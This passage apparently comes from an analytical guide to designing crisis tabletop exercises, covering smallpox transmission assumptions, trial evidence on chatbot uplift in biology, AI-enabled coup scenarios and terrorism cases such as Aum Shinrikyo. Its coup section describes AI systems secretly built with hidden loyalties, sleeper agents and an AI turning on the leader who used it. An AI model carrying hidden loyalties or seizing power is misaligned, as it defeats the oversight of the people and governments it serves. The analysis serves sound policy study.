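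Participants' requests matched the exercise designs quite closely. NTI's participants learned which kind of tool the attackers had used, then joined a commission with a list of ways to control such tools. RAND's participants faced a pandemic that nobody had intended, so they had an obvious reason to want early warning, and the race for similar weapons gave them a reason to ask for intelligence. The plots may not explain the whole difference, because the participants also differed, with NTI's group being international and RAND's exercises concerning American policy.

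Of the requests, surveillance depends least on the plot of either exercise. NTI's organisers also recommended it, and it would help whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Support for restricting AI models appears less general. NTI's participants mostly discussed how to do it, while RAND's disagreed about whether it was the right approach.

### One number, and the dispute over Dark Winter

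The average number of people each case infects can change a scenario more than anything its characters do. Epidemiologists divide an outbreak into generations, each infected by the one before. If the average stays the same, new cases multiply by that average with each generation. Starting from 1,000 cases, an average of 3 leads to 27,000 new cases in the third generation, while an average of 10 leads to 1,000,000.

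Dark Winter assumed that each case infects 10 more people. At the third meeting, a briefer shows the players a projection of 3,000 cases in the first generation, then 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. The script calls these numbers "highly speculative". Its dates are also inconsistent. The briefer's notes put 30,000 cases six days away and 300,000 cases 23 days away, but the chart puts them 12 and 29 days away.

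The figure attracted criticism because the exercise became influential. Scientific American reported that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had cited the scenario several times, and that many scientists found it too extreme, mainly because it had each case infect 10 others for several generations. Other researchers used lower figures. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed 3. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports modellers' estimate of 4 to 6, rising to 10 or 12 in hospitals and in poor, crowded populations. These modellers thought that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks, and that estimates of about 2 had overlooked people who were already immune.

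Dark Winter's designers had some reasons for caution. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) argue in *Rethinking Smallpox* that policymakers have not taken the consequences of a competent attack seriously enough. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* acknowledges that nobody knows how fast smallpox would spread in a rich country today. Few people are now immune. But the players heard only the alarming end of the range. Briefers told them that one case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, which is even higher than the figure in the projection.

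It is harder to defend the assumption that each case keeps infecting 10 people while the country closes schools, isolates patients and vaccinates millions. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* presents data from Europe between 1958 and 1973, where control measures reduced smallpox transmission by about 75 per cent after the first cases. If the same reduction had followed Dark Winter's second generation of cases, the total would have been about 300,000 cases instead of 3 million, even with 10 infections per case at the start. The effect might have been smaller in Dark Winter because its America ran out of vaccine, while Europe had enough.

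A later exercise used quite different numbers. Its published assumptions (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022) give 3 infections per case in the first round of transmission and 0.25 in the second. The organisers chose the lower figure to allow for vaccination and other controls, but a cut of more than 90 per cent may be optimistic. The table applies each assumption to the same 1,000 starting cases.

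| Infections per case | New cases, first generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 0.25 | 3,000 | 750 | 188 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A cabinet facing 188 new cases might keep the schools open, while one facing a million might consider martial law, a subject covered in the legal memo that Dark Winter's attorney general receives. Both cabinets could be reasoning well, and an after-action report might still present their different advice as a lesson about bioterrorism.

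Some of Dark Winter's lessons hold despite the criticism. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) emphasises the lack of vaccine. The script's dose figures show that the shortage came from having 12 million doses for a much larger population, and did not depend much on the assumed 10 infections per case. By 15 December the military and the National Guard had received 1.75 million doses, the first three affected states 3 million and 12 other states 6 million, which left 1.25 million. Frightened voters and governors would probably have demanded doses at 3 infections per case too.

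The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's current web page, *Dark Winter*, describes the modelling inputs as fictional and the exercise as a teaching resource. That is a fair use for the exercise, but the players needed to know this before they saw the chart. A designer can show participants a low, a middle and a high projection, explain what each assumes about control measures, and ask whether their advice would change. If it would, the after-action report should present the advice with the projection it relies on.

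### How much did AI help?

Designers also make an assumption about how AI contributes to an outbreak, but often leave it vague. "The group used AI" could mean that a chatbot answered a beginner's questions or that a specialised tool helped experts design something new. Harvard's Belfer Center treats these as separate problems. It expects AI to lower barriers for inexperienced people in the near term, and regards AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest danger in the longer term.

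The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in summer 2025. The trial randomly assigned each person access to either the internet alone or the internet plus leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

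Chatbots made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The chatbot group also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

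The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a later analysis and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group succeeded in about 7 of every 100 attempts, so this estimate implies about 9 with a chatbot, although anything from 5 to 16 would fit the data. Completing these tasks is also far from making a weapon.

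A scenario in which a chatbot turns a lone amateur into a successful bioterrorist therefore goes beyond this evidence. But the trial cannot show what newer models would do. Chatbots in 2025 often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and participants struggled to get useful answers from them. Either problem could have eased since, but no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also did not cover trained scientists, teams or specialised design tools. NTI's story about KILL-9 involves all three, so the trial isn't evidence for or against it.

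Developers' own assessments are more worrying, though they measure other things. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic found in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 in a trial about acquiring biological weapons. That trial scored written plans, and a better plan doesn't necessarily lead to better laboratory work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have overestimated the need for hands-on skill as a barrier. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the barrier was still real for most beginners in 2025.

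Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, separates two of the claims that scenarios tend to combine. Assessing its own model, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Steph Guerra of RAND took a similar view of the field in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), saying that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

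On that evidence, a designer could label AI's help to a skilled, well-funded group "partly demonstrated". They should label a beginner's success "assumed", along with the new viruses in both NTI's scenario and Viral Uplift.

Attributing the virus to AI matters most when participants recommend restrictions on AI. The 60 million deaths in NTI's scenario depend on how the virus spreads and how many ventilators are available, so a natural virus with the same properties would kill as many people. Organisers could give half their groups the AI version and tell the others that the virus came from an animal. If both halves asked for surveillance but only the first asked for managed access, the organisers would know that the outbreak prompted the request for surveillance and the stated cause prompted the request for managed access.

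## What does an authoritarian scenario need?

Participants in an authoritarian scenario may know exactly who is acting and still disagree about whether anything is wrong. A president who fires a general, for example, could be governing or dismantling the system that gave him that power. In an outbreak, participants may not know who caused the harm, but they agree that people are dying and that someone should stop it.

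Designers have few examples to copy. Mengesha and colleagues treat power concentration as a separate threat class, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations, but no published exercise on an AI-enabled seizure of power appears to report results. The best-documented exercises in this class were about American elections and presidential power, not AI.

### Three plots with different casts

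*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names three groups that might use an AI-controlled military to take power: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its forces, and politicians already in office. These groups could also gain power without an army. An exercise designer can write a different plot for each group.

| Plot | Who seeks power | Who might resist |
|---|---|---|
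| A government entrenches itself | The head of state, loyal ministers and security chiefs | Judges, legislators, officers, civil servants, regional governments, the press, companies that supply the AI |
| A small group or company seizes power | Company executives, or the officials and officers who run an AI project | The company's staff and board, rival developers, the elected government, the armed forces |
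| A foreign authoritarian state gains a decisive advantage | That state's leaders and its AI developers | Other governments, their allies and their own AI companies |

A government that entrenches itself already controls the police, the budget and many appointments. The people who might stop it are mostly those whose cooperation it needs, so the designer should spend more time on their roles than on the leader's.

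A company may rise to power without intending to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes a coup, which a small group plans, from a slow shift in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. A coup scenario gives participants someone to stop, but a scenario about the slow shift needs to open with a less dramatic event, such as a contract renewal in which the company demands terms that no minister would have accepted five years earlier.

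If there is a coup, the designer must also decide whose soldiers carry it out. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, treats subverting an existing army and building a private, AI-controlled force as separate threats. Army officers can refuse to take part in the first, but in the second they receive no orders to refuse and might have to fight the private force.

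The small group could also be inside a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends planning for an "internal coup" by some of the project's own people in about as much detail as America planned for nuclear war during the Cold War. A planning division within the project would write the plan, so the plotters might well have read it, which would make a good inject.

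The foreign plot is the easiest to stage, because a national government can respond to it in the usual way. One example is RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which China races to build AGI. Predd and colleagues report that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

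When a democracy bypasses procedures to beat an authoritarian rival, it also loses some of its protection against its own leaders. A designer could combine the foreign and domestic threats by letting the president acquire emergency powers to deal with China in the first turn and keep them in the second.

### Why this class is hard to stage

In RAND's Day After format, participants act as cabinet members advising a president who wants to end the crisis. If the president is plotting to seize power, they would be working for the plotter. Designers therefore use opposing teams, one for the leader and one for those who might resist, and add players who have not chosen a side. Each of these players needs a power that affects the plot. For example, a judge can suspend an order, a legislature can withhold money, an officer can ask for an instruction in writing, a civil servant can refuse to sign,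 a company can cut off a service, and a newspaper can publish what it knows.

The leader's steps may also be lawful. The Insurrection Act lets an American president deploy the armed forces at home to suppress rebellion, and Barton Gellman, a journalist who helped run the Brennan Center's exercises, explains in the Washington Post that courts have left it to the president to decide when to use it. A briefing that calls such an order a coup settles the question participants came to discuss. A fairer briefing gives the legal basis for each step and leaves the objections to the participants. The organisers can then reveal the steps one at a time and have everyone write down privately the first one they would resist. In a cyber exercise, they might similarly ask when a series of hospital attacks becomes a crisis.

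Some seizures of power have an obvious beginning. Chin uses Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent six months earlier, but the armed forces still overthrew him. A scenario like that can open with the coup. But when a government entrenches itself gradually, there may be no day when anyone would call an emergency meeting. To fit the process into an afternoon, the designer has to skip months between turns, as NTI did in its outbreak exercise, and may leave out the small decisions that mattered most.

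Participants may also take the plot as an attack on their own party. Setting it in a fictional country helps, but the designer must then invent that country's laws, and a former governor playing in the exercise can no longer draw on knowledge of a governor's real powers. Designers who keep the real country usually recruit players from more than one party, as the American exercises of 2020 and 2024 did.

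### The Brennan Center's exercises

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute at New York University, ran five tabletop exercises in May and June 2024. The premise was that an authoritarian candidate had won the presidency, according to the Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project*. The organisers took the new president's undemocratic actions from Donald Trump's public statements about a second term. They did not predict the election result or take a position on how people should vote.

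The 175 participants were Republicans, Democrats and independents, and some had served in Trump's first administration. They included former governors, cabinet members and members of Congress, retired generals and admirals, business executives, and labour and faith leaders. Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official who led the exercises with Gellman and the historian Nils Gilman, describes the casting in *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* in The New Republic. Players took roles close to their own experience, so former senators played senators and retired four-star generals played four-star generals.

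About 35 people played in each six-hour game. The Red team acted for the president and his administration, the Blue team opposed them, and a third team was nonaligned. The colours followed the usual convention in government exercises and did not stand for parties, though everyone who played the president was a Republican or former Republican. In The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, Brooks explains that players in two of the five exercises could act in any area, while the other three exercises focused on immigration, the use of the military at home, and the president's power to regulate, investigate and prosecute.

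One game began on Inauguration Day. Protesters filled city centres, and the president demanded that troops clear them. He invoked the Insurrection Act and tried to take control of the National Guard in all 50 states. Blue's players went to court, but the judge dismissed their case. The House of Representatives moved to cut off the money, so Red's attorney general found funds in an existing budget. A Blue governor deployed her own Guard first and urged its commander to disobey the president. Even a Red governor objected, because he wanted his soldiers at home in case of an emergency.

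In the game, the president fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff after he asked what the mission was and how much force the troops could use, though he had never refused an order. The president also fired another general, who had pointed out that the plan would take about half the forces meant for foreign emergencies. But the president eventually gave up the nationwide call-up, and military leaders talked him out of potentially lethal measures. The defence secretary drafted orders that were lawful on their face, and soldiers went into the streets. The game's controller then rolled two 20-sided dice to decide whether there would be bloodshed, and there was very little.

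Gellman admits that the peaceful ending was luck. The generals' questions are better evidence, because experienced people came up with them on their own and the questions had some effect without a mutiny.

In two of the five games, Red overwhelmed Blue by acting on many fronts at once. One Red administration fired inspectors general and several military officers, opened criminal investigations of its opponents, pardoned people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Prosecutors who objected to false charges resigned or lost their jobs, and Red replaced them. In the game about deporting migrants, Blue relied on lawsuits that moved too slowly. Red also had failures. Brooks reports that one plan to detain millions of migrants failed because Red lacked the money and infrastructure.

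### What the organisers concluded

Gellman's main conclusion is that an authoritarian who controls the executive branch, and cares little about the law, has a structural advantage over anyone who tries to restrain him lawfully. Some of that advantage comes from American law and some from the exercise, since Red had a leader and a programme from the start, while Blue had to assemble a coalition in six hours. Brooks complains that the opposition failed to coordinate, and Gellman reports that many players thought Blue had relied too heavily on lawsuits. A real opposition and a real administration would both have had longer to prepare.

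The two organisers differ on protest. Brooks writes in The New Republic that large protests "consistently backfired", because Red's players described them as riots and used them to justify crackdowns. Gellman describes protesters who stayed peaceful while clergy shielded them, and he still regards large-scale protest as a last defence. Brooks and Gellman may have had different games in mind. There were only five games, and their plots varied, so it would be unwise to draw a general rule about protest from either account.

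They agree more closely on what might help:

- Potential allies could promise in advance to take particular lawful actions if the president crosses a stated line.
- Lawyers, accountants and security experts could organise to protect people whom the government targets.
- Governors, mayors and state attorneys general could find out how far their powers extend before they need them.
- Civil servants could stay in their jobs, insist on proper procedure and ask for legal reviews.

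The players also discovered that none of them knew what to do if the president defied a court. This may be the most useful result, because it doesn't depend on the dice or on how aggressively anyone played Red, and a country needs a plan for this whoever is president.

Trump pardoned most of the Capitol rioters on the first day of his second term and fired inspectors general within the week, as Red had done in the exercises. But the organisers had told Red's players to follow his stated plans, so the match mainly shows that he meant what he had said. It is little evidence of how well a game predicts the response to such actions.

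### The Transition Integrity Project

Brooks and Gilman launched an earlier set of exercises about the 2020 election. *Getting from November to January* (2020), an organiser's essay in The American Interest, argues that people were paying too little attention to the eleven weeks between the vote and the inauguration. The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) reports on four games about that period.

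| | June 2020 | May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Four | Five |
| Players | 67, plus dozens of observers | 175 |
| Teams | Seven teams of two or three people, including both campaigns, both parties' elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public | Red, Blue and Nonaligned, with about 35 people in each game |
| Premise | An unclear result, a clear Biden win, a Trump win without the popular vote, or a narrow Biden win | Trump has won and taken office |
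| How moves succeeded or failed | Argument between teams, rulings by umpires, and dice | Moves and countermoves under a game controller, with dice for at least one outcome |

The organisers in 2020 varied who won, so they could see how each side behaved when it lost. The Trump team cast doubt on the official result in every game, and the report calls that team consistently more ruthless. But in the game where Trump won the Electoral College and lost the popular vote, the Biden team withdrew its concession. Two Democratic governors sent rival electors to Washington, and the Biden team encouraged western states to threaten secession unless Republicans agreed to constitutional reforms. The 2024 premise could not have produced anything like this, because Red had already won and taken office.

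The Transition Integrity Project acknowledged some weaknesses. It had too few players from individual states to know whether legislatures would send electors who contradicted the popular vote, and it had few leaders of protest movements. The organisers also suspected that the military refused to support the Trump team because players were thinking of the caution real officers had shown earlier that month.

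One of the exercise's main findings is weaker than the report suggests. The organisers concluded that a close election might be settled by power rather than by the courts, but they had deliberately not played out legal strategies in detail. After the real election, courts rejected dozens of lawsuits challenging the result. No state legislature sent rival electors, although groups of Trump's supporters in seven states sent their own certificates. The report did correctly identify the joint session of Congress on 6 January as a point of danger.

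### The charge of partisanship

Critics on the right regarded the 2020 exercises as political. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, published a bulletin titled *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020), with a subtitle about seizing power by abandoning the lawful election process. Its *Left Threatens Violence Over Election Loss* called the report "ostensibly non-partisan" and said it cast Trump as the villain. The 2024 exercises drew similar suspicion. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, refers to the "alleged autocratic threats" on which the Brennan Center based them.

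The Transition Integrity Project replied that it took no position on how to vote, that either candidate could win honestly, and that people from both parties had contributed to its recommendations. It also argued that the main threat came from the Trump administration, so treating both sides as equally dangerous would be misleading. In an article reproduced in Election Law Blog's *Rosa Brooks WaPo opinion piece*, Brooks said the organisers had looked for accomplished Republicans as well as Democrats, and wanted to identify the most serious risks in time to avert them.

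In 2024, Gellman said that some of his colleagues were also planning for a Democratic victory. PBS NewsHour's *Democracy advocate examines how Trump is changing the U.S. government* describes exercises on both possible presidencies. Gellman also noted that presidents of both parties, including Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, had done things that would now count as authoritarian. Brooks rejected the idea that the outcome was a liberal fantasy, because former Trump officials and other Republicans in the room had repeatedly raised it.

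These replies address who took part better than how they played. Reed Galen, a co-founder of the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, was on the Red team, and he says in *America's Dark Future* that the organisers asked him to play one of Trump's "ideological freaks". Someone with that opinion of a role may play it as a villain, even if he used to be a Republican. Brooks ended her account of the exercises by urging readers to "stand together against Trump", and a sceptical reader could reasonably wonder whether she would have noticed a result that favoured him.

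A better safeguard would be to have a supporter of the leader play that role and let them explain afterwards why each move seemed justified. Organisers could also run the scenario twice with the parties reversed, so that they and the players could see whether anyone objected to a move only when the other party made it.

Exercises run by political rivals provide another check. The *79 Days Report* (2020), by the conservative Claremont Institute working with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, simulated an ambiguous result in the same election and a struggle that lasted until 6 January. Like the Transition Integrity Project, it concluded that the winner was unlikely to be known on election night. Their agreement is reassuring, though both groups could have predicted this without an exercise because there were so many postal votes to count. In 2024, conservatives again ran their own exercises,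 which, according to the Heritage Foundation, they called the 2024 Transition Integrity Project. If rival groups agreed beforehand on the same scenario and measures, their results would be much easier to compare.

### What AI would change

In the Brennan Center's games, Red's plans slowed down when government employees asked about budgets and legal authority, or when a governor wanted his soldiers at home. AI could remove those people from the process. This is the central argument of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert or go on strike. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI would change this in three ways:

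- *Loyal workforces.* A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. An army might, for example, buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone having decided which comes first.
- *Hidden loyalties.* The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them end up controlling weapons.
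- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military networks.

A plotter might not need the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. AI would also weaken some of the resistance that Brooks recommends. She suggests that work stoppages can be as effective as street protest and less risky, but a strike matters much less to a government that can replace the strikers with AI.

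All of this depends on AI that outperforms leading human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. AI was well short of that when the paper appeared in April 2025. Some parts of the scenario have more evidence behind them than others. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI agents can cooperate in a cyberattack without being told to. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations. A designer should label robots that could replace an army as an assumption.

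In a forum discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human who uses AI to take power makes it easier for the AI to take power instead, because the plotter has to trust the systems and can't easily use people to check them. Davidson and his co-authors accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI turned on its leader. The commenter would also take some comfort if AI systems that could take over a country handed it to the person who had asked for it, because efforts to make AI do what people want would seem to be working. A designer has to decide before play begins whether the plotter's systems will obey him, because resisters might persuade him to stop if they could show that the systems were unreliable.

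A designer could add AI to the Brennan Center's format by letting Red replace the staff of one office with AI each turn. The player who held that office could still speak, but could no longer delay anything. Organisers would record the turn after which Blue's lawful methods stopped working. Davidson and his co-authors expect automation to be gradual, so the scenario would probably be most useful if set at a time when machines do half the work and people could still refuse to do the rest.

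A scenario about hidden loyalties needs a withheld fact and someone who could discover it. For example, an auditor might have time to test only one of the government's three AI systems, with a test that misses a hidden loyalty half the time. The controller could represent exclusive access by giving Red two moves for each of Blue's. These numbers are arbitrary, so organisers should vary them between runs before drawing conclusions from a Red victory.

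The exercise could also vary some of the paper's proposed safeguards. One is that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. In one version, Red could depend on a single company for all its military AI, and in another on three companies, each with a player who can withdraw its service. If Red won just as often with three suppliers, the safeguard would look less useful. This exercise would differ from earlier ones more in content than in method. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, had already proposed using the Brennan Center's exercises as a model, and people replied that at least two groups were already running AI exercises with decision-makers.

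### Companies as powerful as governments

RAND's economic and civil-society games come closest to the corporate version of this threat. Shenk and colleagues report that participants in the 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, repeatedly worried that a few companies in control of transformative AI could become as powerful as governments. Participants feared that such companies would resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracy. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

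But the scenarios were about economic disruption, and no company in them was trying to seize power. The games show that well-informed people fear corporate power when they think about an AI economy, but not how a company would use that power or whether a government could stop it.

*The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, gives reasons to take the fear seriously. It argues that leading AI companies understand their technology better than regulators do and could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute. It also argues that there is no stable balance between these companies and the American government, and cites the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

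The RAND report recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what developers report. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, covering everything from information sharing to emergency intervention. The second recommendation is riskier than it looks, because the emergency powers an elected government could use to stop a coup by a company executive could also let a president with authoritarian aims take control of the company's AI.

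Companies can also be part of the resistance. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research to suggest what businesses and civil society could do where governments fall short. One suggestion is that AI developers set up formal routes for reporting risks to senior management. These would help an engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model, but not if senior management had put it there. A scenario that includes a company should therefore give the engineer someone outside it to tell, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.

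Organisers could test an intervention playbook by running the exercise twice with the same roles and powers. In one run, the chief executive plans to seize power and the president tries to stop it. In the other, the president is the plotter and the company refuses to help. A rule requiring a judge's approval within 48 hours, for instance, might delay the government's response in the first run and protect the company in the second. Participants who had played only one run would probably write a playbook that was dangerous in the other.

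## What does a terrorism scenario need?

The president and the chief executive in those two runs start with an office, a staff and a large budget. Terrorists usually start with far less, so the designer has to work out what they could realistically do before deciding what happens. A terrorism scenario works better if the designer begins with the attackers, because their aims and means determine which attack makes sense, whereas a cyber scenario can begin with a target and a biosecurity scenario with a disease.

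### Who the attackers are

Six traits cover most of what the designer needs to decide.

| Trait | What the designer decides | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology and aim | Whom the group wants to frighten or kill, and how much violence its supporters would accept | More propaganda, tailored to more audiences |
| Size | How many people know about the plot | Less need for helpers in research, translation and publicity |
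| Money | What the group can buy, and how long it can keep going | Savings on labour, but no materials |
| Skill | What members have actually done before | Explanations and help with planning |
| Secrecy | Who might notice the group, and what they would see | Fewer accomplices who could talk, but perhaps a record at an AI company |
| Tolerance of risk | Whether members expect to die, and whether the group would survive a failed attack | Confidence, which may be misplaced |

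These traits are hard to combine. A large group can raise more money and find more skilled people, but it also has more members who might talk to the police. Someone acting alone is harder to detect but can do less. WFMD (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies, in their 2026 threat assessment, consider lone attackers the most likely terrorist threat to the country and Islamic State and al-Qaeda much less able to carry out complex attacks than they once were. A scenario about a large, skilled organisation that nobody has noticed is therefore an exception, and the designer should explain how it stayed hidden.

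AI could let a lone attacker get advice from a chatbot instead of recruiting an expert who might inform on him. The company that runs the chatbot may notice, though, so the exercise designer has to specify whether the attacker uses an open-weight model instead, which would leave the police no company records to search.

Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, describe the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt tools that are cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and on sale to anyone. One of their examples is the man who used smart glasses to scout the area before his attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. A chatbot fits Cronin's description fairly well, but a specialised biological design tool doesn't. A scenario designer who gives a fictional terrorist group such a tool should therefore name the member who knows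 how to use it.

Circumstances outside a group can also push it towards a new tool, and the Council of Europe (2025) discusses these separately from internal reasons. A scenario might have a group turn to AI because the police have arrested its only engineer.

A scenario about an uncontrolled AI system belongs with loss of control rather than terrorism, because the system has no supporters to impress. A workshop note from the ICCT (2026), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, includes AI itself as a possible "terrorist", but that label isn't useful for an exercise.

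### What the group still cannot do

A credible terrorism scenario also states which skills and materials the group lacks. To get them, the group has to recruit, buy or steal, and each attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. If the designer leaves these gaps out, the police have nothing to find before the attack. NTI's fictional extremists, for instance, already had money, trained scientists and a convincing cover.

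The terrorist group's limits should be specific enough for a briefer to use. For example, the group might have money for six months, no members who have worked in a laboratory, and no way to recruit outsiders without risking an informant. If AI has removed a limit, the designer should say which one.

### Police, intelligence and the public

Police and intelligence services dominate the response because the attackers are people who can be found, and who may strike again if they aren't. Hospitals and utilities still have to deal with the damage, but they can do little to prevent a second attack.

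The hardest decision often comes before anyone is hurt, when officials must choose whether to arrest a suspect or wait to learn more. Suppose an AI company suspends a man's account because he keeps asking how to attack a power station, and the police already know the two people he lives with. The police chief wants to arrest him today. The head of the intelligence service wants another week to learn who else is involved, and the prosecutor doubts that chat messages alone would convict him. All three have a reasonable case, and people could die if they wait.

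A terrorism scenario needs people to play the AI company and whoever regulates it. The company and the regulator may not know whom to call. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not list terrorist use of AI as a separate risk. The UK AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without explicitly naming terrorism, and the US government's AI risk framework does not mention terrorism.

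Public communication matters more here than in most crises because terrorists want an audience. If ministers name the group, they may give it the publicity it wanted, but if they say nothing, rumours can spread and people may turn on a minority they blame. Participants should therefore draft the actual statement, because they could easily agree to "reassure the public" without making these choices.

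Police forces already rehearse parts of this response. In August 2026, Los Angeles and UCLA police simulated an attack involving several threats to test their coordination, communication and decision-making, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD, UCLA Police Conduct Counter-Terrorism Training Exercise on Campus* (2026). The exercise doesn't seem to have involved AI. Published counter-terrorism exercises in which the attackers use AI appear to be rare, so designers have to draw on real cases.

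### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful of these cases because it had nearly everything a designer might give a fictional group, and its biological weapons still failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces its growth from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The cult controlled about two dozen properties there, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

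The cult became violent gradually. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then, members had killed a follower who wanted to leave and, later, a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and their crimes made it harder for them to leave. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

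Between 1990 and 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried repeatedly to spread two biological agents and apparently harmed nobody. It was also developing chemical weapons, with more success. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

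Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous organism, and that other obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. AI would plausibly have removed only some of the obstacles related to organisation and resources.

| Obstacle | What happened in Aum | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The programme's head was not trained as a microbiologist | Much of it |
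| Practical skill | Nobody had enough experience of working with living organisms | Perhaps partly |
| Materials | Leaders seem to have feared that the police could trace a legitimate purchase | No |
| Secrecy | After the arrest of three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities | No, though it might need fewer people |
| Judgment | Leaders pressed on after their own tests showed no effect, and kept turning to new projects | Only if they listened |

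The trial by Hong and colleagues supports caution about claims that AI improves practical skill, at least for beginners using the chatbots of 2025. AI's effect on judgment is harder to assess, because a good adviser might have told Asahara to give up on biology. He seems to have almost reached that conclusion himself, since he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

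The main evidence about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on accounts from key insiders. Bleek worked on the early stages of that research, so his account is not independent of it. But Rosenau had already argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that the cult's failure, despite its money and motivation, showed that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people claimed. Aum is still only one case, and Bleek warns that a later group may be less inept.

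The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that size and money may matter less than access. The letters killed five people in the United States and contained phrases such as "Death to America". According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, they seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction, and they influenced President Bush's view of the threat. The FBI eventually concluded that the sole culprit was a researcher who worked on biological weapons for the American government. He already had the skill and the laboratory that Aum's 10,000 members lacked, so AI would have added little. An exercise designer could use the same false lead to see how soon participants settle on a foreign culprit.

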